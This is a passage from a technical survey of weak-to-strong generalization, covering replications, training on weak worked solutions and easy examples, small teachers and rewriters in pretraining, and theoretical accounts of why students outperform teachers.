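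Burns and colleagues tried several other methods, but none reliably improved on ordinary fine-tuning. They used stronger weight decay and dropout, two standard ways to prevent overfitting. They also updated only a small set of added parameters, averaged the model's parameters over the course of training, and trained the student to give consistent answers to rephrased questions.

### Replications on open models

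EleutherAI repeated the language experiment with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the teacher and Llama 3 8B as the student. These models come from different developers, whereas OpenAI's models were pretrained on the same dataset. EleutherAI measured performance by ROC AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The student scored higher than its teacher on all 21 datasets where there was room for a difference.

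The confidence loss outperformed ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.135 in one test and 0.079 in another). This doesn't contradict the original result, because EleutherAI estimates that its two models correspond to sizes at which Burns and colleagues also found little effect. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* gives a stronger reason for caution, since it reports a negative PGR on BoolQ for a student trained with a confidence term.

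EleutherAI's other modifications brought no consistent improvement:

- The trained student relabelled its own training data, and a fresh copy of the large model learned from the new labels. EleutherAI ran two rounds of this.
- The student used its own soft predictions in the confidence term instead of hard ones, or trained only on examples about which it was unsure.
- Simple classifiers, trained on the large model's activations and the weak labels, replaced the student altogether, relabelled its data or removed the labels with which they disagreed most. These generally did worse than ordinary weak-to-strong training.

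EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training may already elicit nearly everything the student knows about these tasks, but warns that the modifications might work better on larger models. It argues that developers need some reliable labels to check whether a student has generalised as they hoped, because the results varied so much between datasets.

*A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* (Ye, Xiao and Hui, 2025) tested tasks closer to the safety of language models. It used GPT-1 and the small and medium versions of GPT-2, which were already old at the time. For safety, the models learned to recognise unsafe requests. For toxicity, they continued a text, and an automatic tool scored the continuation for offensive language. The PGRs below are calculated from the scores beside them.

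| | Teacher | Student | Strong ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, one teacher | 0.725 | 0.750 | 0.863 | 0.18 |
| Safety, several teachers voting | 0.731 | 0.754 | 0.863 | 0.17 |
| Toxicity (lower is better) | 0.259 | 0.222 | 0.200 | 0.63 |

Voting between teachers improved the student slightly but lowered its PGR, because the labels improved more than the student did. For toxicity, Ye and colleagues print a PGR of 0.373, but this is the share of the gap that remained, and their formula gives 0.627. In the legal task, the models judged whether a passage from a privacy policy was relevant to a question. Ye and colleagues report that the student again improved on its teacher, but give no PGR. Because the models and gains were so small, the study suggests that the effect extends to these tasks but does not reliably estimate its size.

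The basic effect has held on newer models. Goel and colleagues found it in 2025 across 12 pairs of models, and in 2026 Uzunoğlu and colleagues' Qwen3 student scored higher than both its teacher and itself before training. To learn when the effect appears, Yao, Wang and colleagues tested hundreds of checkpoints (copies saved at different points in pretraining) from two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo, in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026). Early in pretraining, the strong model failed to outperform its teacher. It succeeded only after enough pretraining, and the transition was fairly sharp. This fits the idea that the labels elicit abilities the student already has.

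The result on reward modelling is harder to update because OpenAI's dataset is private. *DuaShepherd* reports a more favorable result in mathematics. It made labels by multiplying the scores of two reward models, which together reached 49.8% when choosing among solutions to problems from the MATH dataset. Students trained on these labels reached 51.4% with 7 billion parameters and 56.2% with 72 billion. However, there is no strong ceiling for comparison, and the correctness of a mathematical step is much less subjective than a person's preference between responses.

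### Worked solutions instead of single answers

Besides yes-or-no labels, which are either right or wrong, language models learn from longer texts, such as worked solutions to mathematical problems. A weak model's solution may contain several mistakes, or reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. In *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, Yang, Ma and Liu (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on solutions written by three small models. They found that ordinary fine-tuning, which had worked on classification, was inadequate.

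The weakest teacher, Gemma 2B, solved 25.2% of the problems in GSM8K. After fine-tuning on all of Gemma's solutions, Llama 2 70B solved 29.0%. But without fine-tuning, it solved 56.5% when the researchers put four of Gemma's unchecked solutions in the prompt. The student could already do much better than its teacher, but fine-tuning on all the weak solutions suppressed most of that ability. On MATH, a harder set of problems, the fine-tuned student solved 10.0%, below Gemma's 11.6%.

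Yang and colleagues developed a method in two stages to avoid this:

1. The student solves each problem with a few weak solutions in its prompt. The researchers keep only the problems on which student and teacher reach the same final answer, since two different models are less likely to agree on a wrong one. They then fine-tune the student on these solutions.
2. The improved student solves each problem several times. If one answer is common enough, the researchers treat it as correct. They pair a solution that reaches it with one that doesn't, taking one of the two from the teacher, and train the student to prefer the first.

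In one problem, Bob has ten roommates and John has five more than twice as many. The teacher left out the doubling and answered 15, while the student repeatedly gave the correct answer, 25. The teacher's wrong answer thus became useful as an example of what to avoid.

With Gemma as the teacher, the first stage raised accuracy on GSM8K to 56.0% and the second to 64.5%. The best version of the first stage reached 60.1%, so much of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning came from recovering accuracy that prompting could already achieve. The teacher still contributed to the second stage. With Llama 2 7B as the teacher, making the pairs from only the student's own solutions lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, while including the teacher's solutions raised it by 3.6. On MATH, the second stage helped with one training algorithm and hurt with another.

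Fine-tuning helped less with the next generation of models. Yang and colleagues report that prompting alone brought out most of Llama 3 70B's ability on GSM8K and MATH, and that further training had little effect or made the model worse. They therefore moved to OlympicArena, a much harder set of problems, with Llama 3 8B as the teacher. The teacher scored 11.8%, and the 70B student scored 12.5% after ordinary fine-tuning and 15.7% after both stages. The test had only 313 questions, so the two-stage method's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning is ten more correct answers.

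Including the working in a label appears to matter as much as the answer. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) compares worked solutions with bare answers, using DeepSeek models.

| | Teacher | Student | Strong ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, worked solutions | 74.8% | 75.2% | 80.4% |
| GSM8K, answers only | 14.6% | 13.6% | 30.9% |

On MATH, the student scored 3.4 points above its teacher when trained on worked solutions and 3.2 points below it when trained on bare answers. Unlike a bare wrong answer, a flawed solution may still contain many correct steps for the student to learn from. Even so, the performance gap recovered (PGR) on GSM8K was only 0.07 with worked solutions, well below typical results for classification.

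A small teacher may also have a skill that the large student lacks. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) pairs a weak model that has learned to reason at length with a stronger one that has not. The teacher's text therefore shows the student how to work through a problem as well as an answer, and "weak" refers to the teacher's size or accuracy, not its training.

### From easy questions to hard ones

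Weak models often do well on easy examples and badly on hard ones. One way to avoid their errors is to train the student only on easy examples with clean labels, in the hope that it will also improve on hard ones. This approach, called easy-to-hard generalization, differs from weak-to-strong training in that the labels are correct but cover only part of the task.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested it on science questions, general knowledge and school mathematics. They sorted the questions by several measures of difficulty, including school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. Their main tests used hard questions, and they measured success by the supervision gap recovered, or SGR:

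$$\text{SGR}=\frac{\text{easy}-\text{untrained}}{\text{hard}-\text{untrained}}.$$

Here "easy" and "hard" are the scores of a model trained on easy or hard questions, and "untrained" is its score without either. The baseline is the untrained student instead of a weaker teacher, which avoids the main weakness of PGR. SGR was between 70% and 100% for Llama 2 70B, usually with only eight or ten easy examples in the prompt. For some science questions, easy examples worked as well as hard ones.

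Easy questions can even be the better choice, since they are usually cheaper to label and have fewer labeling mistakes. When Hase and colleagues assumed that hard questions cost twice as much to label, spending the same budget on easy ones gave better results on hard questions more often than not. In a test on high school and college science, training on easy questions with 10% of the labels wrong also worked better than training on hard questions with 20% wrong.

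The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew. On college science questions, SGR was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade examples. Hase and colleagues could not rule out that the models had seen some of the test questions during pretraining. Because they needed correct answers to measure the results, they could not test questions that nobody can answer reliably.

Burns and colleagues found a clearer limit in chess, where models fine-tuned on easy puzzles did no better on the hardest puzzles than before fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse. The models did improve on the full test set, and often on puzzles somewhat harder than those they were trained on. A few easy science questions may be enough to elicit knowledge a model already has, but the easy puzzles apparently did not teach the models to find difficult moves.

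*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) trains one model to solve easy math problems and a reward model to score solutions to them. The reward model then scores solutions to harder problems, either to choose among them or to provide rewards for reinforcement learning. The paper reports that this generalizes better to hard problems than training on easy solutions alone.

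## Can small models help pretrain larger ones?

The students in the experiments above were already pretrained when they first saw weak labels. A small model can also help during pretraining. It can supply its probabilities as extra training targets, or select or rewrite the text that the larger model trains on. Clean labels are plentiful in pretraining, because the text itself shows which token (a word or part of a word) comes next. The small model therefore has to add something to these labels rather than replace them.

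### Distillation in reverse

In ordinary distillation, the teacher is the better model. Yuan, Tay and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization*, tried the opposite on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. With clean labels alone, the small classifier MobileNetV2 reached 68.4% accuracy and the larger ResNet18 reached 75.9%. When ResNet18 learned from both the clean labels and MobileNetV2's soft labels, it reached 77.3%, a gain of 1.4 points. In other pairs on this dataset, the student gained between 0.5 and 1.5 points, and the most accurate students gained least.

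Much worse teachers also helped. After a single pass through the training data, ResNet18 classified only 15.5% of the photographs correctly, yet its soft labels raised MobileNetV2's accuracy from 68.4% to 70.7%. A fully trained ResNet18 raised it to 71.1%, so most of the benefit did not depend on the teacher's accuracy.

The training loss explains how this is possible. If *y* is the clean label, *p* the teacher's probabilities and *q* the student's, the loss is

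$$L=(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(q,y)+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

The first part, the data term, pulls the student towards the clean label. The second part, the distillation term, pulls it towards the teacher. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero when they match. The weight *α* sets the balance. At a temperature of 1, minimising this loss is the same as training on a mixed label, in which answer *k* has the probability

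$$\tilde y_k=(1-\alpha)\,y_k+\alpha\,p_k.$$

This mixed label always includes the clean label, unlike the one in Burns and colleagues' confidence loss. The correct answer therefore gets a probability of at least 1 − *α*, and every other answer gets at most *α*. The teacher only affects how the remaining *α* is divided, so when *α* is below 0.5, the correct answer has the highest probability however bad the teacher is.

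Soft labels can be useful even when the way they divide probability among the wrong categories contains no information. Label smoothing, a standard technique for discouraging overconfidence, replaces the teacher's probabilities with equal ones. With 100 categories and *α* at 0.1, the correct category gets 0.901 and each of the others gets 0.001. Yuan and colleagues argue that distillation is a form of label smoothing with a learned distribution. A high temperature makes even a poor teacher's labels nearly uniform, so they work much like smoothed ones. To test this, they replaced the teacher with a hand-designed distribution that always gave the highest probability to the correct category and contained no information about which categories resemble each other. It worked about as well as ordinary distillation.

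*When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) gives a reason to doubt that smoothing is the whole explanation. It reports that teachers trained with label smoothing produced worse students than teachers trained on hard labels, even when smoothing made the teachers more accurate. Students of the smoothed teachers did no better, and sometimes worse, than students trained directly on smoothed labels. According to the paper, smoothing erases information in the relative sizes of the teacher's scores. The two findings are compatible if almost any teacher provides some smoothing and a good one also provides information about the categories. On CIFAR-100, the barely trained ResNet18 improved MobileNetV2 by 2.3 points, and the fully trained one improved it by 2.7.

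### Weak teachers in language-model pretraining

Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, tested the same mixed loss on language models. They trained 24 teachers, using four sizes from 0.7 to 8 billion parameters and six amounts of text from 10 to 300 billion tokens. They then used each teacher to help train a student with 1.7 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens. At every position in the text, the student learned from the actual next token and from the teacher's probabilities for all 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary. Lu and Liu tried six values of *α* between 0.2 and 1, and compared the best result with a student trained on the same text in the same order without a teacher.

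They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy. A perplexity of 12 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. The table shows the relative improvement in perplexity on unseen text from the student's own training source and from 11 other sources, such as computer code and court cases. It also shows the relative improvement in accuracy on 15 sets of multiple-choice questions.

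| Teacher | Perplexity, same source | Perplexity, other sources | Question accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion parameters, 10 billion tokens | −2.9% | −3.2% | −0.5% |
| 0.7 billion parameters, 30 billion tokens | −1.2% | −0.5% | +1.3% |
| 0.7 billion parameters, 50 billion tokens | −0.3% | +1.6% | +0.7% |
| 0.7 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | +0.9% | +4.4% | +1.5% |
| 1.7 billion parameters, 50 billion tokens | +1.0% | +3.5% | +1.5% |
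| 1.7 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | +3.3% | +7.6% | +4.3% |
| 8 billion parameters, 30 billion tokens | +3.2% | +5.4% | +4.3% |
| 8 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | +4.0% | +7.2% | +2.8% |

The small teacher trained on the least text made the student worse on every measure. Another teacher of the same size, trained on as much text as the student, did not improve the student's results on text like its training data, but did improve them on text from other sources.

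The smallest gains in accuracy may be due to chance. The student without a teacher answered 40.1% of the questions correctly, so a relative gain of 1.3% is only about half a point. Two models with 3.8 billion parameters that differed only in their random seed scored 42.9% and 42.2%. Lu and Liu also chose the best of six values of *α* separately for each measure, which makes lucky results more likely. Perplexity varied much less between seeds, so its improvement on other sources is better evidence that weak teachers helped.

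A small teacher can also take more compute to train than the student. The teacher trained on 300 billion tokens was about as good as the student would have been without help, with a perplexity of 12.5 compared with 12.2 on familiar text. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so this teacher took about two and a half times as much compute to train as the student. Using it makes sense mainly if it already exists, which is often the case because a developer training a new model usually has the previous generation available.

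Small teachers had more mixed effects on larger students. When teacher and student both read 50 billion tokens, a teacher with 0.7 billion parameters worsened an 8-billion-parameter student's perplexity by 3.2% on familiar text but improved it by 1.4% on other sources. A teacher the same size as the student improved perplexity by 0.8% on familiar text and 7.1% on other sources. Xie and colleagues also found that larger teachers produced better students in image classification.

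### Why the data term matters

The best *α* was usually 0.2 for the weakest teachers and 0.8 for strong ones. An *α* of 1 removes the data term, so the student learns only from the teacher, as in a strict weak-to-strong experiment. With the 0.7-billion-parameter teacher trained on 50 billion tokens, this made the student's perplexity on familiar text 21.8% worse than training without a teacher. That works out to about 14.8, barely better than the teacher's 14.9, even though the student had more than twice as many parameters.

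Burns and colleagues used pretrained students, which usually outperformed their teachers. Lu and Liu trained their student from random parameters, so it had no existing abilities for the teacher's labels to elicit. This agrees with Yao and colleagues' results for models early in pretraining.

Lu and Liu also examined which tokens the teachers helped with, using about 500,000 tokens for each model. They grouped the tokens by how uncertain the student trained without a teacher was about them. Distillation improved perplexity by at most about 1% on the easiest tokens and by about 4% to 12% on the hardest, depending on the teacher. They argue that label smoothing should help most on easy tokens, because it mainly corrects overconfidence there. But they calculated label smoothing's benefit from a formula instead of training a student with it, so the comparison is indirect.

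They then checked whether the correct token was among the top ten predictions of the teacher and of the student trained without a teacher. On 2% to 5% of tokens, only the teacher's top ten included it, and distillation improved the student's perplexity on these tokens by 30% to 40%. On another 2% to 4%, only the unaided student's top ten included it, and distillation made perplexity 55% to 65% worse. A worse model can therefore still improve a student, because the two make somewhat different mistakes. The data term limits the damage when the teacher is wrong. The perplexity changes probably exaggerate both effects, since the tokens were chosen by where the unaided student had failed or succeeded, and any newly trained model would tend to do better on the first group and worse on the second.

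### When a stronger teacher is less useful

Strengthening the teacher did not always help. Among teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, the 1.7-billion-parameter model improved the student's accuracy by 4.3%, the 3.8-billion-parameter model by 3.5%, and the 8-billion-parameter model by 2.8%. The 8-billion-parameter teacher had given a larger gain, 4.3%, after training on only 30 billion tokens. Its benefit for text from other sources peaked at 8.9% after 100 billion tokens, then fell to 7.2%.

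The student did no worse with any of these strong teachers than with no teacher. The differences in accuracy are about as large as the difference between runs with two random seeds, so the results are better evidence that the benefit levels off than that it declines. Lu and Liu suggest that a small student has trouble matching the probabilities of a much larger, highly trained model. A developer with several old models should therefore test more than the strongest one.

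### Distilling early and then stopping

A weaker teacher can also save training time without improving the finished model. In *Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation Accelerates Visual Learning*, Li, Chai and Heide (2026) add a distillation term at the start of training, raise and later lower its weight, and regularly test the student against the teacher. They permanently remove the term once the student equals or beats the teacher in two consecutive tests. After that point, the teacher's labels would mostly hold the student back.

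With ResNet-18 as the teacher, ResNet-50 reached 65% accuracy on ImageNet after 4 epochs (passes through the training data) instead of 19, a speedup of about 4.8 times. The speedup depended on the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the model's parameters. This result used Muon, and the speedup fell to 2.9 times with AdamW and 1.6 times with SGD. For object detection, where a model locates objects in an image, a student model reached the target in 6 epochs instead of 10, a speedup of about 1.7 times. Li and colleagues also report a speedup of 2.5 times for diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. The speedups for two of their student models are 2.7 and 1.5 times.

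These numbers measure how soon a student passes an early milestone. In the fastest ImageNet run, the student finished at 77.1% accuracy with or without the teacher, far above the 65% target. Someone who needs the final accuracy will get a much smaller speedup than the headline figure. The speedups are also measured in epochs or training steps, so they leave out the compute needed to train the teacher and run it on the student's data.

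The choice of teacher matters a great deal. With MobileNetV3-S, a weaker classifier, ResNet-50 needed 37 epochs to reach 65% instead of 19. The object detection experiment isolates the effect most clearly, because it used three checkpoints of the same teacher:

| Teacher's score | Epochs to reach a score of 20% |
|---|---|
| No teacher | 10 |
| 12.8% | 9 |
| 19.5% | 6 |
| 26.2% | 9 |

Li and colleagues recommend a teacher up to 15% less accurate than the fully trained student. They found that labels from much weaker teachers were too uncertain to be useful, and that labels from strong teachers were too sharp for a student to match early in training.

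Lu and Liu saw a related pattern in language models. A high *α* made the loss fall faster at first with every teacher, but with weak teachers it led to a higher final loss than a low *α* did. Removing the distillation term partway through training might keep the early speedup without raising the final loss, but Lu and Liu kept *α* fixed throughout, so they did not test this.

### Rewriting needs less ability than supplying knowledge

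Most developers of language models now distil by training on text that a teacher writes, instead of on its probabilities. Some of this text comes from the teacher's own knowledge. Cosmopedia, for instance, is a collection of more than 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories that the large model Mixtral 8x7B wrote on given topics. Other collections consist of web pages that a model has rewritten, for example as tutorials or as questions and answers.

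Rewriting existing text is easier than writing from scratch because the source supplies the facts. A model that writes a chapter on the tides from its title alone has to know how tides work, and its mistakes go into the training data. If it instead turns a web page about tides into questions and answers, it has to understand the page and follow a format. The larger model can benefit even though the rewritten page contains no new information. Rewriting can remove padding and bring the content closer to the form in which people will later ask for it. Where good text is scarce, it also gives the larger model a second version to learn from.

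In *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (2025), DatologyAI tested how much general ability a rewriter needs. The company sells data curation, and the paper presents its rewriting method, BeyondWeb. Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters rewrote the same web text with the same instructions, and DatologyAI trained a separate student on each version. The rewriters scored between 59.6% and 66.6% on general benchmarks, but the students all scored between 48.9% and 49.9%. The lowest-scoring rewriter, OLMo-2-7B, produced the best student. Four models are too few to show that general ability doesn't matter, especially since all of them were competent enough to do the job.

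### How large does the rewriter have to be?

In another experiment, DatologyAI used Llama 3 models of three sizes to rewrite text for a student with 1 billion parameters. The student was trained on 10 billion tokens of web text and 10 billion tokens of rewritten text. A comparison student, trained on the same web text twice, averaged 45.5% on 14 benchmarks. Rewriting with a 1-billion-parameter model raised the average to 47.3%, and rewriting with 3-billion and 8-billion-parameter models raised it to 48.8% and 49.2%. Most of the gain from using a larger rewriter came from the increase from 1 billion to 3 billion parameters. However, the smallest rewriter was as large as the student, so this experiment does not show that a small model can help a larger one.

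In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) had five sizes of the open model Gemma 3 turn web pages into mathematical word problems with solutions. They then trained student models of four sizes on 21 billion tokens, half of them rewritten and half original. The table gives each student's average score on 12 benchmarks.

| Student's parameters | 270-million rewriter | 1-billion rewriter | 4-billion rewriter | 12-billion rewriter | 27-billion rewriter |
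|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million | 10.96 | 12.14 | 11.50 | 11.49 | 11.50 |
| 1.2 billion | 13.80 | 15.31 | 15.06 | 14.68 | 14.76 |
| 2.9 billion | 13.80 | 15.97 | 14.75 | 16.40 | 15.72 |
| 6.2 billion | 14.39 | 16.85 | 16.69 | 17.06 | 16.69 |

For the largest student, replacing the smallest rewriter with the 1-billion-parameter one added almost 2.5 points, and replacing that with the 12-billion-parameter one added only another 0.2. The 27-billion-parameter rewriter did slightly worse than the 1-billion-parameter one. Niklaus and colleagues conclude that a rewriter needs about 1 billion parameters and that a larger one is not worth the extra compute. Even the smallest rewriter helped somewhat. The 1.2-billion-parameter student scored 11.82 when it trained only on the original pages and 13.80 when the smallest rewriter had rewritten half of its text.

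A model with 1 billion parameters can therefore help to pretrain one with 6.2 billion. But the smaller model, Gemma 3, may well have been the more capable of the two throughout the experiment. It is a finished model that can follow instructions, while the student trained on only 21 billion tokens, a short run by current standards. The experiment shows that rewriting does not need a large model, but not that a developer can improve a frontier model with a less capable one.

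### REWIRE and the case for larger rewriters

REWIRE (2025) used Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, to improve web pages that a quality filter would have thrown away. According to Niklaus and colleagues, its developers claim that good rewriting inherently requires larger models. REWIRE's instructions are more demanding than most, because the model has to take the role of an expert, reason about the page and plan a new version before writing it.

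Size made more difference when Niklaus and colleagues used REWIRE's instructions. Rewriters with 270 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters led to scores of 13.29, 13.72 and 14.58, so REWIRE's claim may be true of its own instructions. But changing the task raised the score more than enlarging the model did. The word problems from the 1-billion-parameter rewriter led to a score of 15.31, higher than the 4-billion-parameter rewriter achieved with REWIRE's instructions.

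Niklaus and colleagues compared rewriters with 1 billion and 12 billion parameters on source pages of different quality. For most instructions, they found no consistent advantage for the larger one, although low-quality pages could have required a better rewriter because they have more to repair.

The choice of model family also mattered. Across four kinds of instruction, training on text from SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, led to an average score of 16.55, compared with 14.49 to 15.54 for other families of about that size. Judging rewriters only by whether they followed instructions would have favored the wrong model, because only 68% of SmolLM2's word problems had complete solutions, while all of Qwen 3's followed the required format. But Qwen 3's output was repetitive, and in a larger sample 7,619 of 10,000 texts began with the same word. SmolLM2's training had included rewriting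 tasks, and its more varied text was more useful to the student.

Rewriting data with small models takes much less computation. Niklaus and colleagues used SmolLM2 to produce 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 processor hours. They estimate about 352,000 hours for REWIRE's 400 billion tokens on the same type of processor, 24 times as many.

### How much rewritten text should a student read?

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on ordinary web text, but with large amounts of training data, a mixture of one-third rewritten and two-thirds ordinary text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster. Textbooks that a 7-billion-parameter model had written from its own knowledge helped less, and a student trained on them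 alone had a notably higher loss than one trained on the web. This supports the distinction between rewriting and supplying knowledge, although the textbooks also differed from the rewritten pages in style.

Kang and colleagues also report that rewriters larger than about 8 billion parameters did not necessarily produce better data. Niklaus and colleagues suggested a lower threshold of 1 billion, and DatologyAI suggested 3 billion, but all three groups found that increasing the rewriter's size eventually stops helping. The exact threshold depends on the instructions, the model family and the test.

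The groups disagree more on the best proportion of rewritten text. Kang and colleagues recommend around 30%, while Niklaus and colleagues got their best results with 60% to 80%. One likely reason is that Kang and colleagues measured how well students predicted ordinary text, while Niklaus and colleagues measured how well they answered benchmark questions. Training on web pages rewritten as questions and answers helps students more with benchmarks than with predicting web text. Niklaus and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and their students trained on rewritten text did worse on some tests of common sense than those trained on ordinary web text.

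Kang and colleagues also expect larger students to tolerate less rewritten text, based on the trend among their models. In the experiments by Niklaus and colleagues, adding rewritten text produced a gain of 4.7 to 5.2 points at all four student sizes. The largest student had 6.2 billion parameters, so neither result settles what would happen with a frontier model.

The strongest evidence that rewriting reduces the need for real text comes from an experiment whose generator was much larger than its student. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) gave a 300-million-parameter student 200 million tokens of web text and had an 8-billion-parameter model rewrite each page 32 times. Without the rewritten pages, the student would have needed an estimated 1.48 times as much real text to reach the same loss. Joining all versions of a page into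 one long "megadoc" raised this figure to 1.64. Splitting the original page into sections and inserting explanations of how each led to the next raised it to 1.80.

The generator had more than 25 times as many parameters as the student, so some of the improvement may come from knowledge the generator added. Kim and colleagues chose an existing model because training a capable generator from scratch would have been too expensive. They argue that distillation does not explain all of the gains, partly because more capable students benefited more in their tests. They do not show that a generator weaker than the student would produce the same savings.

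### Choosing which text to keep

Small models also select pretraining text. A classifier scores each web page for quality, and the developer keeps the high-scoring pages. The classifier must need little compute per page because it reads far more text than the student eventually will. Its mistakes have different effects from wrong weak labels because it may discard a good page or keep a bad one, but it doesn't change what the page contains.

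The judgement such a classifier applies usually comes from elsewhere. FineWeb-Edu, a widely used collection of educational web pages, relies on scores from 0 to 5, which Niklaus and colleagues trace to Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a model with 70 billion parameters. The small classifier approximates the larger model's ratings of educational value with much less compute per page, so its usefulness is not evidence that a small model can judge text well by itself.

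These educational ratings are a helpful but imperfect guide to which pages make good training text. Niklaus and colleagues trained one student on pages that scored 4 or 5 and another on pages that scored 0 or 1. The first reached 11.82 on their benchmarks and the second reached 8.83. A third student, trained on another curated web collection called DCLM, reached 13.77, so the pages rated most educational were not the best training text available. Low-scoring pages can also be worth rewriting. Replacing half of the high-scoring text with rewritten versions of low-scoring pages raised the student's result from 11.82 to 12.99.

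## Why can a student outperform the model that labelled its data?

To outperform its teacher, a student has to fit the correct labels more closely than the wrong ones, even though the training data doesn't show which are wrong. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and more than one may apply in the same experiment. Each depends on assumptions about the teacher's errors, the student or the data, and most of the proofs are for models much simpler than a language model.

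### Averaging out random errors

Suppose that each weak label is wrong with probability *r*, whatever the review says. The student doesn't learn from any single review in isolation, but from what many reviews have in common. If a share *p* of the reviews that mention a refund come from dissatisfied customers, the share that the teacher labels "dissatisfied" is

$$\tilde p=(1-r)\,p+r\,(1-p),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \tilde p-\tfrac12=(1-2r)\left(p-\tfrac12\right).$$

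If the teacher is right 70% of the time, *r* is 0.3. When 60% of these customers are dissatisfied, the teacher labels 54% of the group as dissatisfied. That is still a majority, so with enough reviews the student learns the same rule from the weak labels as from clean ones, and can become more accurate than the weak labels.

However, it needs more of them. The errors shrink the student's evidence from 10 points above one half to 4 points, a factor of 1 − 2*r* = 0.4, while the random variation between samples stays about the same. That variation falls with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting a gap 2.5 times smaller takes 2.5², or 6.25, times as many. A weak label therefore carries about

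$$(1-2r)^2=0.4^2=0.16$$

of the information in a clean one. At 70% accuracy, 100,000 weak labels are worth about 16,000 clean labels. At the 60% accuracy of the shop's small model, they are worth about 4,000, and at 50% they are worth nothing. The approximation works best when *p* is close to one half. If 90% of customers who mention a refund were dissatisfied, a weak label of 70% accuracy would carry only about 0.06 of a clean label's information, although a pattern that strong takes few labels to learn anyway. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on what each kind of label costs.

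This calculation assumes random errors, but a model's errors are usually systematic. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) points out that the teacher is a fixed function of its input, so standard theories of learning from noisy labels don't apply. The teacher's errors can still average out if they are unrelated to the patterns the student can learn, so the student's own limitations are important.

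### Errors the student cannot represent

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) studies tasks where a model predicts a number, such as a star rating. The student keeps its pretrained representation, the features it computes from an input, and trains only a final layer that combines them. If some combination gives the right answer but none reproduces the teacher's errors, the student cannot copy those errors.

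Suppose a customer's rating depends only on how serious the complaint is, but the review's length may also affect a model's prediction. We can describe each model by the weights it gives these two features. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, a model's mean squared error is the squared distance between its weights and the true ones.

- The true weights are (1, 0).
- The teacher's weights are (1.2, 0.6). It overreacts to complaints and wrongly takes length into account, so its error is 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.40.
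- The student's representation does not include length, so its weights must have the form (*a*, 0).

Training on the teacher's ratings makes the student minimise (*a* − 1.2)² + 0.6². The best choice is *a* = 1.2, which gives an error of 0.2² = 0.04 against the true ratings. This is 90% less than the teacher's error, although the student never saw a true rating. The student still overreacts to complaints because it could represent that part of the teacher's error and so copied it.

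The student's final disagreement with the teacher, which Charikar and colleagues call the misfit, is 0.6² = 0.36. This is also the improvement, 0.40 − 0.04. To see why the two match, let *f* be the true function, *w* the teacher and *s* the student, and write ‖*w* − *f*‖² for the mean squared difference between two functions. Expanding the square gives

$$\|w-f\|^2=\|w-s\|^2+\|s-f\|^2+2\langle w-s,\;s-f\rangle,$$

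where the angle brackets denote the average product of the two differences. Training selects the *s* that is closest to *w* among all the functions the student can learn. If *f* is one of those functions, and so is every mixture of *s* and *f*, then moving from *s* a little towards *f* cannot bring the student closer to the teacher. That is only possible if the last term is zero or positive, so

$$\underbrace{\|s-f\|^2}_{\text{student's error}}\;\le\;\underbrace{\|w-f\|^2}_{\text{teacher's error}}-\underbrace{\|w-s\|^2}_{\text{misfit}}.$$

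When the student can choose any weights for its features, as in the example, the last term is zero and the gain equals the misfit. The student is then the projection of the teacher onto the set of functions the student can learn, and the result is Pythagoras's theorem.

The proof assumes that the loss is the squared error, that the student finds the best fit over the whole population of inputs, and that the functions available to the student form a convex set, meaning that the set contains every mixture of its members. Training a final linear layer satisfies the last condition, but fine-tuning a whole network generally does not. Charikar and colleagues also prove a version for a finite sample and a student that can only approximate the true function. This version has extra error terms that shrink as the sample grows and the student's best possible fit improves. *Relating Misfit to Gain in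 Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to other losses, including the cross-entropy used in classification. For students whose functions do not form a convex set, the paper analyses mixtures of *k* strong models and obtains a similar result with an error term that shrinks to zero as *k* grows.

In this theory, flexibility alone doesn't make a model strong, because a student that could represent everything would match its teacher exactly and gain nothing. Charikar and colleagues illustrated this with two-layer and eight-layer networks. With plenty of pretraining data, the eight-layer network learned the better representation and improved on its two-layer teacher. With much less data, the two-layer network learned the better representation and the roles reversed. In that case, the student's disagreement with its teacher measured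 how much accuracy it had lost. A developer therefore can't tell from the amount of disagreement alone whether a student has improved.

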